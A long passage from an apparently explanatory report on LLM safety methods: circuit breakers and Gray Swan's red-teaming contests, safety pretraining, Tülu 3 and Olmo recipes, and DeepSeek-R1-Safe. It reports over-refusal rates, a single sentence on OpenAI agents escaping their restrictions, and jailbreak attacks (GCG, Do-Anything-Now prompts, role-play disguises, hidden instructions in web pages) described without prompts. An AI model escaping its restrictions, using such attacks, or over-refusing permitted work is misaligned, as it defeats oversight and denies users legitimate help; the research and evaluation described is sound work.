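Zou and colleagues also adapted the method to models that read images and to agents that call other software. The agent test used 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. When the tester forced Llama 3 to begin by naming the tool it would use, the model complied with 82% of the requests without the method and 14% with it. These tests covered single requests and not long conversations, which Zou and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

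The people who built the defence had also built much of the test. Zou, Phan and Dan Hendrycks had helped create HarmBench, and Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson had helped invent GCG. The team also used some of HarmBench's attack cases to choose their training settings. They knew the strongest attacks better than almost anyone, but they also had a company with a product based on the result. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found the defence weaker than first reported, and describes overly optimistic tests of new defences as a recurring problem that goes back to early work on image recognition. The table is therefore good evidence that circuit breakers beat ordinary safety training against the attacks of early 2024, but much weaker evidence about attacks designed to defeat them.

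### From Cygnet to a testing business

Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with what the paper calls "other representation control" methods. It gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten conditions, and it outscored the original Llama 3 on both tests of ability. But the over-refusal test didn't include Cygnet, so the paper doesn't show whether it achieved that safety score by refusing too much.

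The team published the code for circuit breakers, so anyone with the Llama or Mistral weights can make the same change. Cygnet's additional components are harder to reproduce because they are described so briefly. Gray Swan offered Cygnet free through a chat page, and the company's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* presents the model as a demonstration. Cygnet was one of Gray Swan's two products at launch. The other, Shade, was a tool sold to companies for continually testing their own AI systems.

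Gray Swan's *Latest News* now lists Shade beside Cygnal, which monitors and protects models while they run. Monitoring is probably easier to sell, since customers can keep using another developer's model, whereas Cygnet required them to switch to a small Llama. The original paper had already tested a related method, in which a small classifier read the model's internal representations and stopped any answer that looked harmful, leaving the model itself unchanged. Across five conditions, Llama 3 gave harmful answers 6.8% of the time with the best classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers, at the same rate of over-refusal. The attackers in that test did not know about the classifier, so it would probably do worse against attackers who did.

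Gray Swan also runs contests with prizes for breaking AI models. Its contest site is also called Arena but has no connection with the leaderboard company. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), contestants in the first competition, in September 2024, broke some open Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. A participant wrote in *Gray Swan AI* that the company entered three of its own Cygnet models among the 25 in one of its contests, which had $40,000 in prizes. The site hid the models' names from contestants, though.

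By October 2026 Gray Swan was testing models before release for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its latest contest concerns instructions hidden in web pages and other material that an agent reads, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan also holds private contests for AI labs, sometimes using models without their safeguards, and vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

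A developer that pays for such tests usually wants to find flaws before criminals do, so it has reason to want a thorough tester. Its interest is less clear when it publishes the results. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* advertises that developers have cited its research team in their system cards, which accompany new models and report their safety tests. A clean result in a system card helps to sell the model, and the developer chooses which tester to hire next time.

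### Moving safety to the start of training

Circuit breakers alter a finished model. Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon later tried to make the base model safer in the first place. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that post-training mostly suppresses what a model has learned from harmful web pages without removing it. They therefore changed the web pages before the model learned from them, in four steps:

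1. **Scoring.** GPT-4o-mini graded sample pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team trained a small classifier on its grades. Each page in the full collection then received a score from the classifier and another from the language model Qwen 2.5. The team used the higher of the two because they preferred to flag too much.
2. **Rewriting.** Llama 3.1 rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the danger or the history. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. This produced about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).
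3. **Refusals and moral lessons.** The team turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, gives a reason and, where it can, suggests an alternative. They then had Llama turn these dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
4. **Marking.** The team scattered a special marker through harmful passages so that the model would learn to associate the two. When the finished model writes, a procedure called SafeBeam considers several continuations at once and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker.

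The team wrote the grading instructions and the rules for a good refusal, but models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta applied them to the pages. The choice of model affected the grades. Llama 3.1, which the team tried as a grader, gave an article about a student's automatic sunglasses a 4 for "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

Maini and colleagues trained several models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave all of them the same ordinary post-training, including safety examples, and found that they looked about equally safe. The team then fine-tuned each model on harmless school maths problems and repeated the safety tests. The ordinary model's rate of harmful answers nearly quadrupled:

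| Training data | Harmful answers after maths training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removing every doubtful page made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned how to respond to a harmful request. The result matters for open-weight models, since many users fine-tune them for a task and may weaken the safety training by accident. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards, because this fine-tuning was benign. The last step also depends on SafeBeam, and someone who runs the downloaded model with ordinary software does not get its protection.

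The changes did not seem to reduce ability. The model trained on unfiltered pages averaged 42.8% on nine standard tests, and the one trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons averaged 42.9%. But the models were too small for some of these tests to detect a loss. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, they scored 27.4% and 28.8%. The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. The paper reports no increase in refusals of 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, yet its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

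The team released the best model as SafeLM, along with the classifier, the rewritten pages, the refusals, the moral lessons and the tests for base models. SafeLM is too weak to compete as an assistant, so the data may be more useful than the model. But only developers who train their own base model can use the data as intended.

### Follow-up work in 2026

The same group then tested when to introduce the safety data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One was trained on the altered data from the start. Others were trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of training before the altered data was added, and another was trained only on safe pages throughout.

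Without SafeBeam, the models that started receiving the altered data 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% gave the best result. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant. The model trained only on safe pages was again the least safe before post-training, which strengthens the earlier finding about filtering.

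An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. All the evidence comes from models of 1.7 billion parameters, so a developer planning a model 20 times larger would have to test the schedule again.

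Other researchers have tried a similar approach with different material. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines how text about AI in the training data affects a model's later alignment. The researchers added synthetic text to an existing training mix and found that it improved alignment, with a marginal effect on general ability. They argue that developers are more likely to adopt such a method because it needs no new algorithm and can be combined with normal post-training.

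### Kolter's overlapping roles

In January 2026 Kolter's website listed him as a professor and head of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon, co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, and a director of OpenAI, where he chaired the board's safety and security committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, still listed him as the committee's chair. Fredrikson is Gray Swan's chief executive.

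The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report. O'Brien (2025) suggested in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter might have one of the most important roles in the technology industry.

When Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, both OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon University publicly described him as a chief expert at Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan. His website adds that he co-founded Gray Swan, which matters more for judging a conflict of interest because founders normally hold shares.

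Research papers have been less consistent about listing Gray Swan as an affiliation. Kolter gave both Gray Swan and Carnegie Mellon on the circuit breakers paper. The title page of *Safety Pretraining* lists Carnegie Mellon for all nine authors, including Kolter, and Gray Swan only for Zou. Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* nevertheless lists the paper among the company's own research. Affiliations therefore don't always show whether a company had an interest in a result.

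The conflict is most direct at OpenAI. Gray Swan tests OpenAI's models before release, and Kolter's committee decides whether they are safe enough. If the committee relies on Gray Swan's findings, its chair is relying on a company that he helped found and that has a financial reason to keep OpenAI as a customer. Gray Swan also tests models for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have to trust that what Gray Swan learns about their unreleased models will not reach a director of OpenAI, their competitor. None of this is evidence of misconduct. Disclosure lets others watch for misconduct but does not remove the conflict. Kolter could reduce the conflict by stepping aside whenever the committee considers Gray Swan's work, and OpenAI could reduce it by giving the committee results from testers with no tie to its members.

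One supporter told The Bradford Era that Kolter's technical knowledge should help him understand how AI systems can fail. Few directors have exposed a flaw in their company's main product before joining, as Kolter did. In the same article he said, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." This is a good argument for outside testers such as Gray Swan, but it is somewhat weaker when the tester's co-founder sits on the board of the company being tested.

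Hendrycks, another Gray Swan co-founder, handled a similar conflict of interest by giving up his stake. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm in 2024 backed SB-1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. Stricter rules on safety testing could have brought Gray Swan more business. The company published a statement about the bill and its founding team that year. Giving up a stake removes the financial interest, but fewer researchers might start safety companies if everyone with a board seat or a policy role had to do the same.

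By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions in a series of incidents, and Kolter had not commented publicly on them. TechCrunch asked OpenAI for his view of the company's approach to safety and received no answer.

That month Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, joined Kolter's committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Gray Swan's public contests come closer to that standard than its private ones because anyone can enter and try to break the models.

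## Tülu and Olmo: complete training recipes from Ai2 and the University of Washington

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed Olmo 3, is a Seattle nonprofit, not a university. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, and it had about 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire. It works closely with the University of Washington (UW), mainly because the two share senior researchers. Ali Farhadi was a UW professor throughout his time as Ai2's chief executive, and Hanna Hajishirzi held a UW post while co-leading Ai2's Olmo models. Noah Smith is a UW professor and a senior research director at Ai2.

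Unlike most university labs, Ai2 has its own computing clusters, salaried engineers, and legal and communications staff. It has developed two families of language models with UW researchers. Tülu is a post-training recipe that the team applied to Meta's base models. Olmo starts from Ai2's own base models, so Ai2 can publish the data and code for every stage of training. Apertus, from Switzerland, and K2, from Abu Dhabi, are also fully open.

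### What went into Tülu 3

Nathan Lambert joined Ai2 from Hugging Face in October 2023 and started assembling a large post-training project in the summer of 2024. He recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the goal was to start from Meta's Llama 3 base model and beat Meta's own post-training. When the team finished in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data.

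Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3* that they met the goal. Across 12 tests, their eight-billion-parameter (8B) model averaged 65.1, compared with 62.9 for Meta's model of the same size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, at a similar size, scored higher than both, with 66.5. At 70 billion parameters (70B), the Tülu 3 model averaged 76.2 and Meta's averaged 74.1.

The team collected about 23 million prompts, nearly all from one set of maths problems, and chose 939,344 for supervised fine-tuning. They left out ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data, because the people who posted those conversations had never agreed to let them be used for training. They kept answers written by people or by leading models and had GPT-4o write many of the rest, so Tülu 3 was trained partly on an OpenAI model's answers, as Alpaca had been.

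To limit contamination, the team searched the training prompts for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in a test. If matches with a single training prompt covered more than half of a test question, they counted the question as contaminated. They then dropped whole data sets or removed the matching examples, including 11.3% of one maths collection and 5.4% of WildChat, a set of real conversations. Searching by meaning might have caught reworded questions too, but the team found the method could not reliably tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject.

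The final training runs were cheap. The 8B model needed six hours on 32 H100 chips for supervised fine-tuning, ten hours on eight chips for preference training, and another 74 hours on eight chips for the last stage and its reward model. That makes 864 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $2 per GPU-hour. Four H100s would take nine days if they had enough memory. The 70B model needed roughly 7,400 GPU-hours, or about $15,000. These figures exclude the team's many experiments to choose the data and settings, and the cost of the base model, which Meta paid.

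### Direct preference optimization

For the second stage, the team gave each prompt to four models chosen at random from a pool. In part of the data, one of the answers came from Tülu. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team labeled the answer with the highest average "chosen" and picked the "rejected" answer at random from those with lower averages.

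The team chose GPT-4o as the judge because it was easy to use, cheap and fast, but Meta's largest Llama worked about as well. In a trial with 10,000 prompts, models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3, and models trained on Llama's averaged 57.2.

To learn from these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model in training with a frozen copy made before the stage began. Let x be the prompt, y₁ the chosen answer and y₂ the rejected one. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training would write answer y, and π₀(y|x) the frozen copy's probability of writing the same answer. Tülu 3 used a version that also divides by each answer's length in tokens, |y|:

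L = −log σ( (β/|y₁|) × log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − (β/|y₂|) × log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logarithms are natural. The constant β, which the team set to 5, controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss.

Suppose the prompt asks how to kill a Python process. The chosen answer explains the command in 20 tokens, and the rejected answer refuses in 10. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

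After some training, the model is 7.4 times as likely as the frozen copy to give the explanation (a logarithm of 2) and about one-twentieth as likely to refuse (a logarithm of −3). The first term is 5/20 × 2 = 0.5 and the second is 5/10 × (−3) = −1.5. Their difference is 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. The size of the next update from this pair is proportional to 1 − σ, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong.

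The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. If the logarithms were −2 for the explanation and −5 for the refusal, the terms would be −0.5 and −2.5, and the loss would again be 0.13, even though the model had become less likely to give the explanation. DPO teaches a model to prefer one answer to another but doesn't guarantee that it will produce the preferred one more often.

Dividing by length matters because every token adds to the total, so a long answer can otherwise produce a large logarithm simply by being long. In the team's early trials, the length-normalized version of DPO was the only one that improved the model's average score. The team also tried the older method of reinforcement learning with a reward model. Without much tuning, it scored slightly lower than DPO, and it took 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one for DPO.

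### Rewards for answers a program can check

Lambert and colleagues named the last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A correct answer earns the model 10 points and a wrong one nothing. Training then maximises

R = v − β × D

where v is the 10 or 0 and D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The final 8B model used a β of 0.05. If D is 20, a correct answer earns 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 points and a wrong one −1.

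The team used 29,946 prompts. Half were maths problems with known answers, and half were instructions with results a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The 8B model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Its scores on harder maths and on following instructions each rose by one or two points. The 70B model gained less than a point on those two and nothing on GSM8K.

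These gains were on familiar kinds of problems, since the training problems came from the training sets of the same maths tests. When the team lowered the penalty for drifting, the model's average across all tests usually fell, a sign that training was raising the reward at the expense of other skills. The team acknowledged that others had already used checked answers to improve maths alone. Tülu 3 made the technique one stage of a general recipe. Such rewards later became central to training reasoning models, though Lambert admits that Ai2 reacted too slowly when those models arrived.

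### The safety data

The safety data for supervised fine-tuning consisted of 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 10,983 from CoCoNot. Together they made up 11.8% of the prompts for that stage. Researchers at Ai2 and their collaborators had built all three data sets in earlier projects.

WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contain harmful and harmless examples of both direct requests and jailbreak-style prompts. Language models wrote many of the prompts, and others came from real conversations or paid annotators. CoCoNot covers a wider range of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, including questions with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as a person. It also includes harmless prompts that resemble these requests, and the team found that they helped prevent over-refusal.

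WildGuard is also the name of a classifier trained for the same line of work. It takes a prompt and an answer and predicts whether each is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The Tülu team used the refusal label to score its safety tests.

The researchers decided which categories of request Tülu should decline, but OpenAI's models influenced how it declined them. The original answers in WildGuardMix came from a weaker model, so the team had GPT-4o write new ones.

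To see what the safety data contributed, the team trained an 8B model without it. The average safety score after supervised fine-tuning dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the other 11 tests barely changed (57.1 with the data, 56.5 without), so safety training did not reduce this model's other abilities. The score of 74.7 without safety data suggests that a model can learn a fair amount of refusal from ordinary training data, perhaps because models such as GPT-4o wrote so many of the answers.

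### How safe the models were

The safety score averages six tests. In the table, a higher number means that the model refused harmful prompts more often and, in the two tests that include harmless prompts (*XSTest* and WildJailbreakTest), answered the harmless ones more often. Do-Anything-Now consists of 300 prompts that wrap harmful requests in jailbreaks collected from the internet.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
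|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| *XSTest* | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 45.0 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Average | 75.2 | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Tülu was safest after the first stage of training. By the end, the number of Do-Anything-Now prompts it failed to refuse had risen from 35 to 114. One likely reason is that harmlessness wasn't among the four qualities GPT-4o rated. Another is that the team chose among versions by their average score over 12 tests, with safety counted as one. A 7.6-point fall in safety therefore lowered the average by only 0.6 points, and gains on other tests more than made up for it.

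Scores on *XSTest* improved slightly as the others declined, which may mean that the later stages corrected some over-refusal. The main results combine its harmless and harmful prompts into one score. The final score of 93.3 implies about 30 mistakes. If all 30 were refusals of the 250 harmless prompts, the over-refusal rate would be 12%, still far below Llama 2's 38%.

The tests also favoured Tülu in some ways. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest come from the same projects as 90% of its safety training data. The team removed overlapping prompts, but the style remained familiar. Averaging only the other four tests changes the picture:

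| Model | All six tests | Without the two related tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 85.5 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.0 | 90.8 |

The smaller Tülu keeps a clear lead. The larger one falls behind Qwen, mostly because it refused only 67.7% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts, while Qwen refused 93.3%. The team also applied the recipe to Meta's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The resulting Tülu averaged 86.7 across all six tests, and Meta's own version averaged 86.8.

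The team also set aside a second group of tests, which they did not look at during development, to check whether they had tuned the recipe too closely to the first. The second group covered every skill except safety. The safety scores therefore come entirely from tests the team watched while making its choices, and from a classifier that Ai2 researchers had helped build. These scores are good evidence that the safety data worked, but weaker evidence of how Tülu would handle unfamiliar attacks.

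### From Tülu to Olmo

Tülu 3 could be fully open only from post-training onwards, because Meta did not release Llama's training data. Ai2 did release the training data for Olmo 2, along with the code, logs and intermediate versions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to six trillion tokens. Lambert's team also handled post-training for the Olmo 2 models.

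Olmo 3 kept the three stages of post-training, but Ettinger and colleagues built new data sets for every stage of development and released two kinds of finished model. The Think versions write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct versions give shorter, more direct replies. They call the 32B Think model the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release. It came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on their reasoning tests, although it was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Alibaba hasn't released the base version of that Qwen model, so outsiders can't see what its post-training changed.

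Ai2 continued the line in 2026 with Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that again has Think and Instruct versions. Ai2's Hugging Face page lists 2.93 million examples in one supervised fine-tuning set for the Think version, about three times as many as Tülu 3 used. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share a design and a training recipe, so researchers can compare how abilities develop at different sizes. The next day it released a 4B research agent that it had trained entirely in simulated search environments, as described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. These models are research tools and are not meant to rival commercial assistants.

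### What outsiders have done with the recipes

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several studies that depended on more than a model's final weights. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo's training data and internal representations to study demographic bias in medical uses. They also checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Another group from the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and MD Anderson Cancer Center studied how Olmo 3 reasons about drug names.

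The drug-name study used infini-gram, a search engine Ai2 built for very large collections of text. If Olmo makes an odd claim about a medicine, a researcher can search the training data for documents that contain the same words. An exact match can reveal copied text or a repeated error, but it can't prove that a particular document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from many differently worded pages.

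Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and intermediate versions to study contamination. They showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models seem to have improved more than they have. Searches for runs of identical tokens, like the one the Tülu team used, can miss these copies.

Outsiders can also repeat one stage of training without rerunning the others. The Tülu team released the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of training, along with the data for each step. To test whether the missing harmlessness rating caused the drop in safety, a student could start from the first of these versions, add the rating and run DPO again. For the 8B model, the original DPO run took 80 GPU-hours, or about $160. New ratings and repeat runs would add to the cost, but the project would still be feasible for many university labs.

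Evidence of wider use is less precise. Lambert writes that he heard many graduate students say they were building on Olmo when he visited a leading university. Ai2 reported more than 50 million downloads of its models and data sets between spring 2024 and August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*. That figure also covers robotics and other models, and automated systems may download the same file many times.

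A firmer example comes from the Allen Institute, a separate organisation whose research includes the brain. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* advertises a joint project to adapt Olmo to data from single brain cells, starting with Alzheimer's disease, using Ai2's post-training tools. This is still a collaboration with Ai2 itself. It is harder to tell how far companies have copied the recipes, because they can use published data or methods without saying so.

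### Who pays for Olmo

Ai2's money came first from Paul Allen's company, Vulcan, and later from his estate. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions and launched publicly in August 2025.

That year Ai2 also won a five-year award worth $152 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The award funds Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project to build open models for scientific research. Smith leads the project, and Hajishirzi was a co-principal investigator. The project's new computing cluster began operating in spring 2026.

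The award averages about $30 million a year. At the price Ettinger and colleagues used, that would rent the chips for about 11 runs like Olmo 3's each year, if the project spent nothing on salaries or experiments. This is a lot of money for academic research, though the largest AI companies spend far more.

NVIDIA has a commercial reason to want Olmo to be popular, since people who train and run open models mostly need chips like the ones it sells, but it has no obvious reason to influence which requests Olmo refuses. The award is for scientific research, so safety work has to compete with other uses of the money. Google has a more direct interest in one of Ai2's newer projects. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open climate tool.

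### The departures of 2026

On March 12, 2026, Ai2 announced that Farhadi was stepping down. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left too, and Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, said Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models. Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether such work was the best use of charitable money.

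Later that month, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that both were joining Microsoft, along with Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Ai2's models for images and text. The three researchers kept their UW professorships. Shortly before the move, Hajishirzi had represented Ai2 on a panel about the future of open models at NVIDIA's annual conference.

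GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. Among them were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that they had joined the company's Superintelligence team and that their work included post-training. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that by August Farhadi was leading that team and describing a long-term mission to make Microsoft self-sufficient in AI.

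Ai2 called this "a small number of departures" and said its mission hadn't changed. The number is small for an institute of 200 people, but those who left included the leaders of its best-known project.

A change in Ai2's funding contributed to the departures, according to unnamed sources who spoke to GeekWire, though ambition and pay may also explain some of them. The Fund for Science and Technology had been giving Ai2 an annual budget and was moving to grants for individual proposals. The sources expected it to favour practical applications over building general open models. The fund said that its strategies were still under development and that Ai2's work remained the same. All of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded when Farhadi left, but the researchers had reason to be unsure who would pay for later models.

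Lambert also left, but to keep working on open models elsewhere. He wrote that he never got another big post-training project started after Olmo 3. He thought fully open post-training recipes were as far behind the leading companies' methods as they had ever been, and were "falling further behind".

Ai2 had already published the data, code and methods, so Microsoft could have studied the recipes without hiring anyone. It hired the authors anyway, which suggests that much of what they knew was not in the documentation. Lambert's account also suggests this. He describes a team effort that would be very hard to replicate, and says he sent 40% more internal messages than anyone else at Ai2 to get Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 finished.

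The joint posts with UW gave the programme limited protection, because a professorship is a secure job outside Ai2 that makes it easier for a researcher to try working at a company. UW keeps its professors and their students keep their advisers, but the new models those professors help to build will belong to Microsoft. Smith's position offers some protection, since he remains at both institutions and leads the project with the longest guaranteed funding.

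Ai2's recent output has moved towards applications. Its *Latest research* lists nine posts between October 22 and November 25, 2026, on robots, satellite data, crop maps, tools for scientists and tests of language models. None announces a new general-purpose language model. Olmicro and DR Tulu 2 followed within a week, so Ai2 is still researching language models, though smaller ones.

Anyone can download Olmo 3 and resume training from one of its intermediate versions, which would be impossible if Ai2 had released only a paper or a hosted chatbot. If Ai2 stopped maintaining the model, another university could take it over, but that university would need the chips to retrain a 32B model, people who understood the code, and a funder willing to pay for upkeep as well as new research.

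## DeepSeek-R1-Safe and other university versions of DeepSeek-R1

Few developers publish as much as Ai2, so university researchers who want to make a strong model safer usually start from a company's weights and know little about how the model was trained. In 2025 several groups chose DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had trained to imitate R1's output, a method called distillation.

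R1 was capable and free to download, but it was also easy to misuse. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it with 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench and reported that every attack succeeded (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a large safety gap between R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and found that distilling R1 into a smaller model had weakened that model's safety training. Better reasoning also made R1's harmful answers more useful to an attacker. Its chain of reasoning sometimes contained dangerous material even when the final answer did not.

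### What Zhejiang University and Huawei released

DeepSeek-R1-Safe came out in September 2025. Zhejiang University's cybersecurity school developed it with Huawei, which supplied 1,000 of its Ascend AI chips for training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the project, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang.

Huawei announced the model on the same day as its plans for future chips, and it had a commercial reason to want the project to succeed. DeepSeek had reportedly tried to build its next model on Huawei's chips but returned to NVIDIA's after technical problems, according to *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025). A safety-tuned R1 let Huawei show that its chips could handle a model of that size.

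The public README, Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, lists four steps:

1. Build a set of safe, legally compliant training data.
2. Use supervised training to introduce safety constraints.
3. Adjust the model's behaviour with reinforcement learning, including learning from human feedback.
4. Test both safety and general ability.

The README describes each step in one line. It describes the training data as a corpus in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples include safe replies and the reasoning behind them. The README does not specify which foreign laws the team used or how it handled conflicts between them.

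The README describes the corpus as suitable for training, fine-tuning and testing, but links only to the weights. The project's folder contains a version of MindSpeed-LLM, Huawei's general software for training language models, and a script for running the finished model, but no corpus or training script for DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Outsiders can therefore run the model but cannot repeat its safety training. It is only open-weight, although The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025* describes it as "fully open-sourced".

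DeepSeek-R1-Safe is hard to run. The instructions call for at least eight of Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, and the user has to edit the script on each server and start all eight together. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.3 terabytes. Several of the required software components were still in development when the team wrote the instructions. A typical academic researcher with four GPUs could not test the model, regardless of the licence.

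The project's file history shows the original upload and one later change, which updated the documentation after a move between code-hosting sites, from Gitee to GitCode. The model is in Huawei's public collection of models for Ascend chips, but the README lists no one responsible for fixing new jailbreaks.

China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, had already released a different model, also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, in March 2025. Its developers, all company employees, fine-tuned R1 and its six smaller versions on about 50,000 examples of safety instructions and ordinary reasoning. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, but its results are not evidence about Zhejiang's model.

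### What the 83% score can hide

Huawei said that DeepSeek-R1-Safe was "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harmful requests, including toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. The success rate fell to about 40% when testers disguised the requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. The overall score was 83%. Huawei said the model's general ability fell by less than 1%.

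The overall score depends on how much weight each kind of prompt carries. Suppose that only these two groups counted, with success rates of 100% and 40%, and that plain prompts had a weight of w:

100w + 40(1 − w) = 83

This gives w = 43/60, or about 72%. The calculation is only an illustration, since the launch figures did not include weights and the real score may include other tests. But it shows that a composite score can depend very little on the hardest cases. With these weights, a model that stopped only 20% of disguised attacks would still score 77%. DeepSeek-R1-Safe would score 70% if the weights were equal.

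Huawei also said that its model beat the original R1 and a large Qwen model by 8% to 15%. If these are percentage points, the original R1 scored somewhere between 68% and 75%, yet it had failed all 50 of the Cisco team's attacks. Both results can be correct, because Huawei's test included plain requests as well as jailbreaks. The contrast suggests that the original R1 earned most of its score on requests it already handled well, so a composite score like this is a weak measure of resistance to determined attackers.

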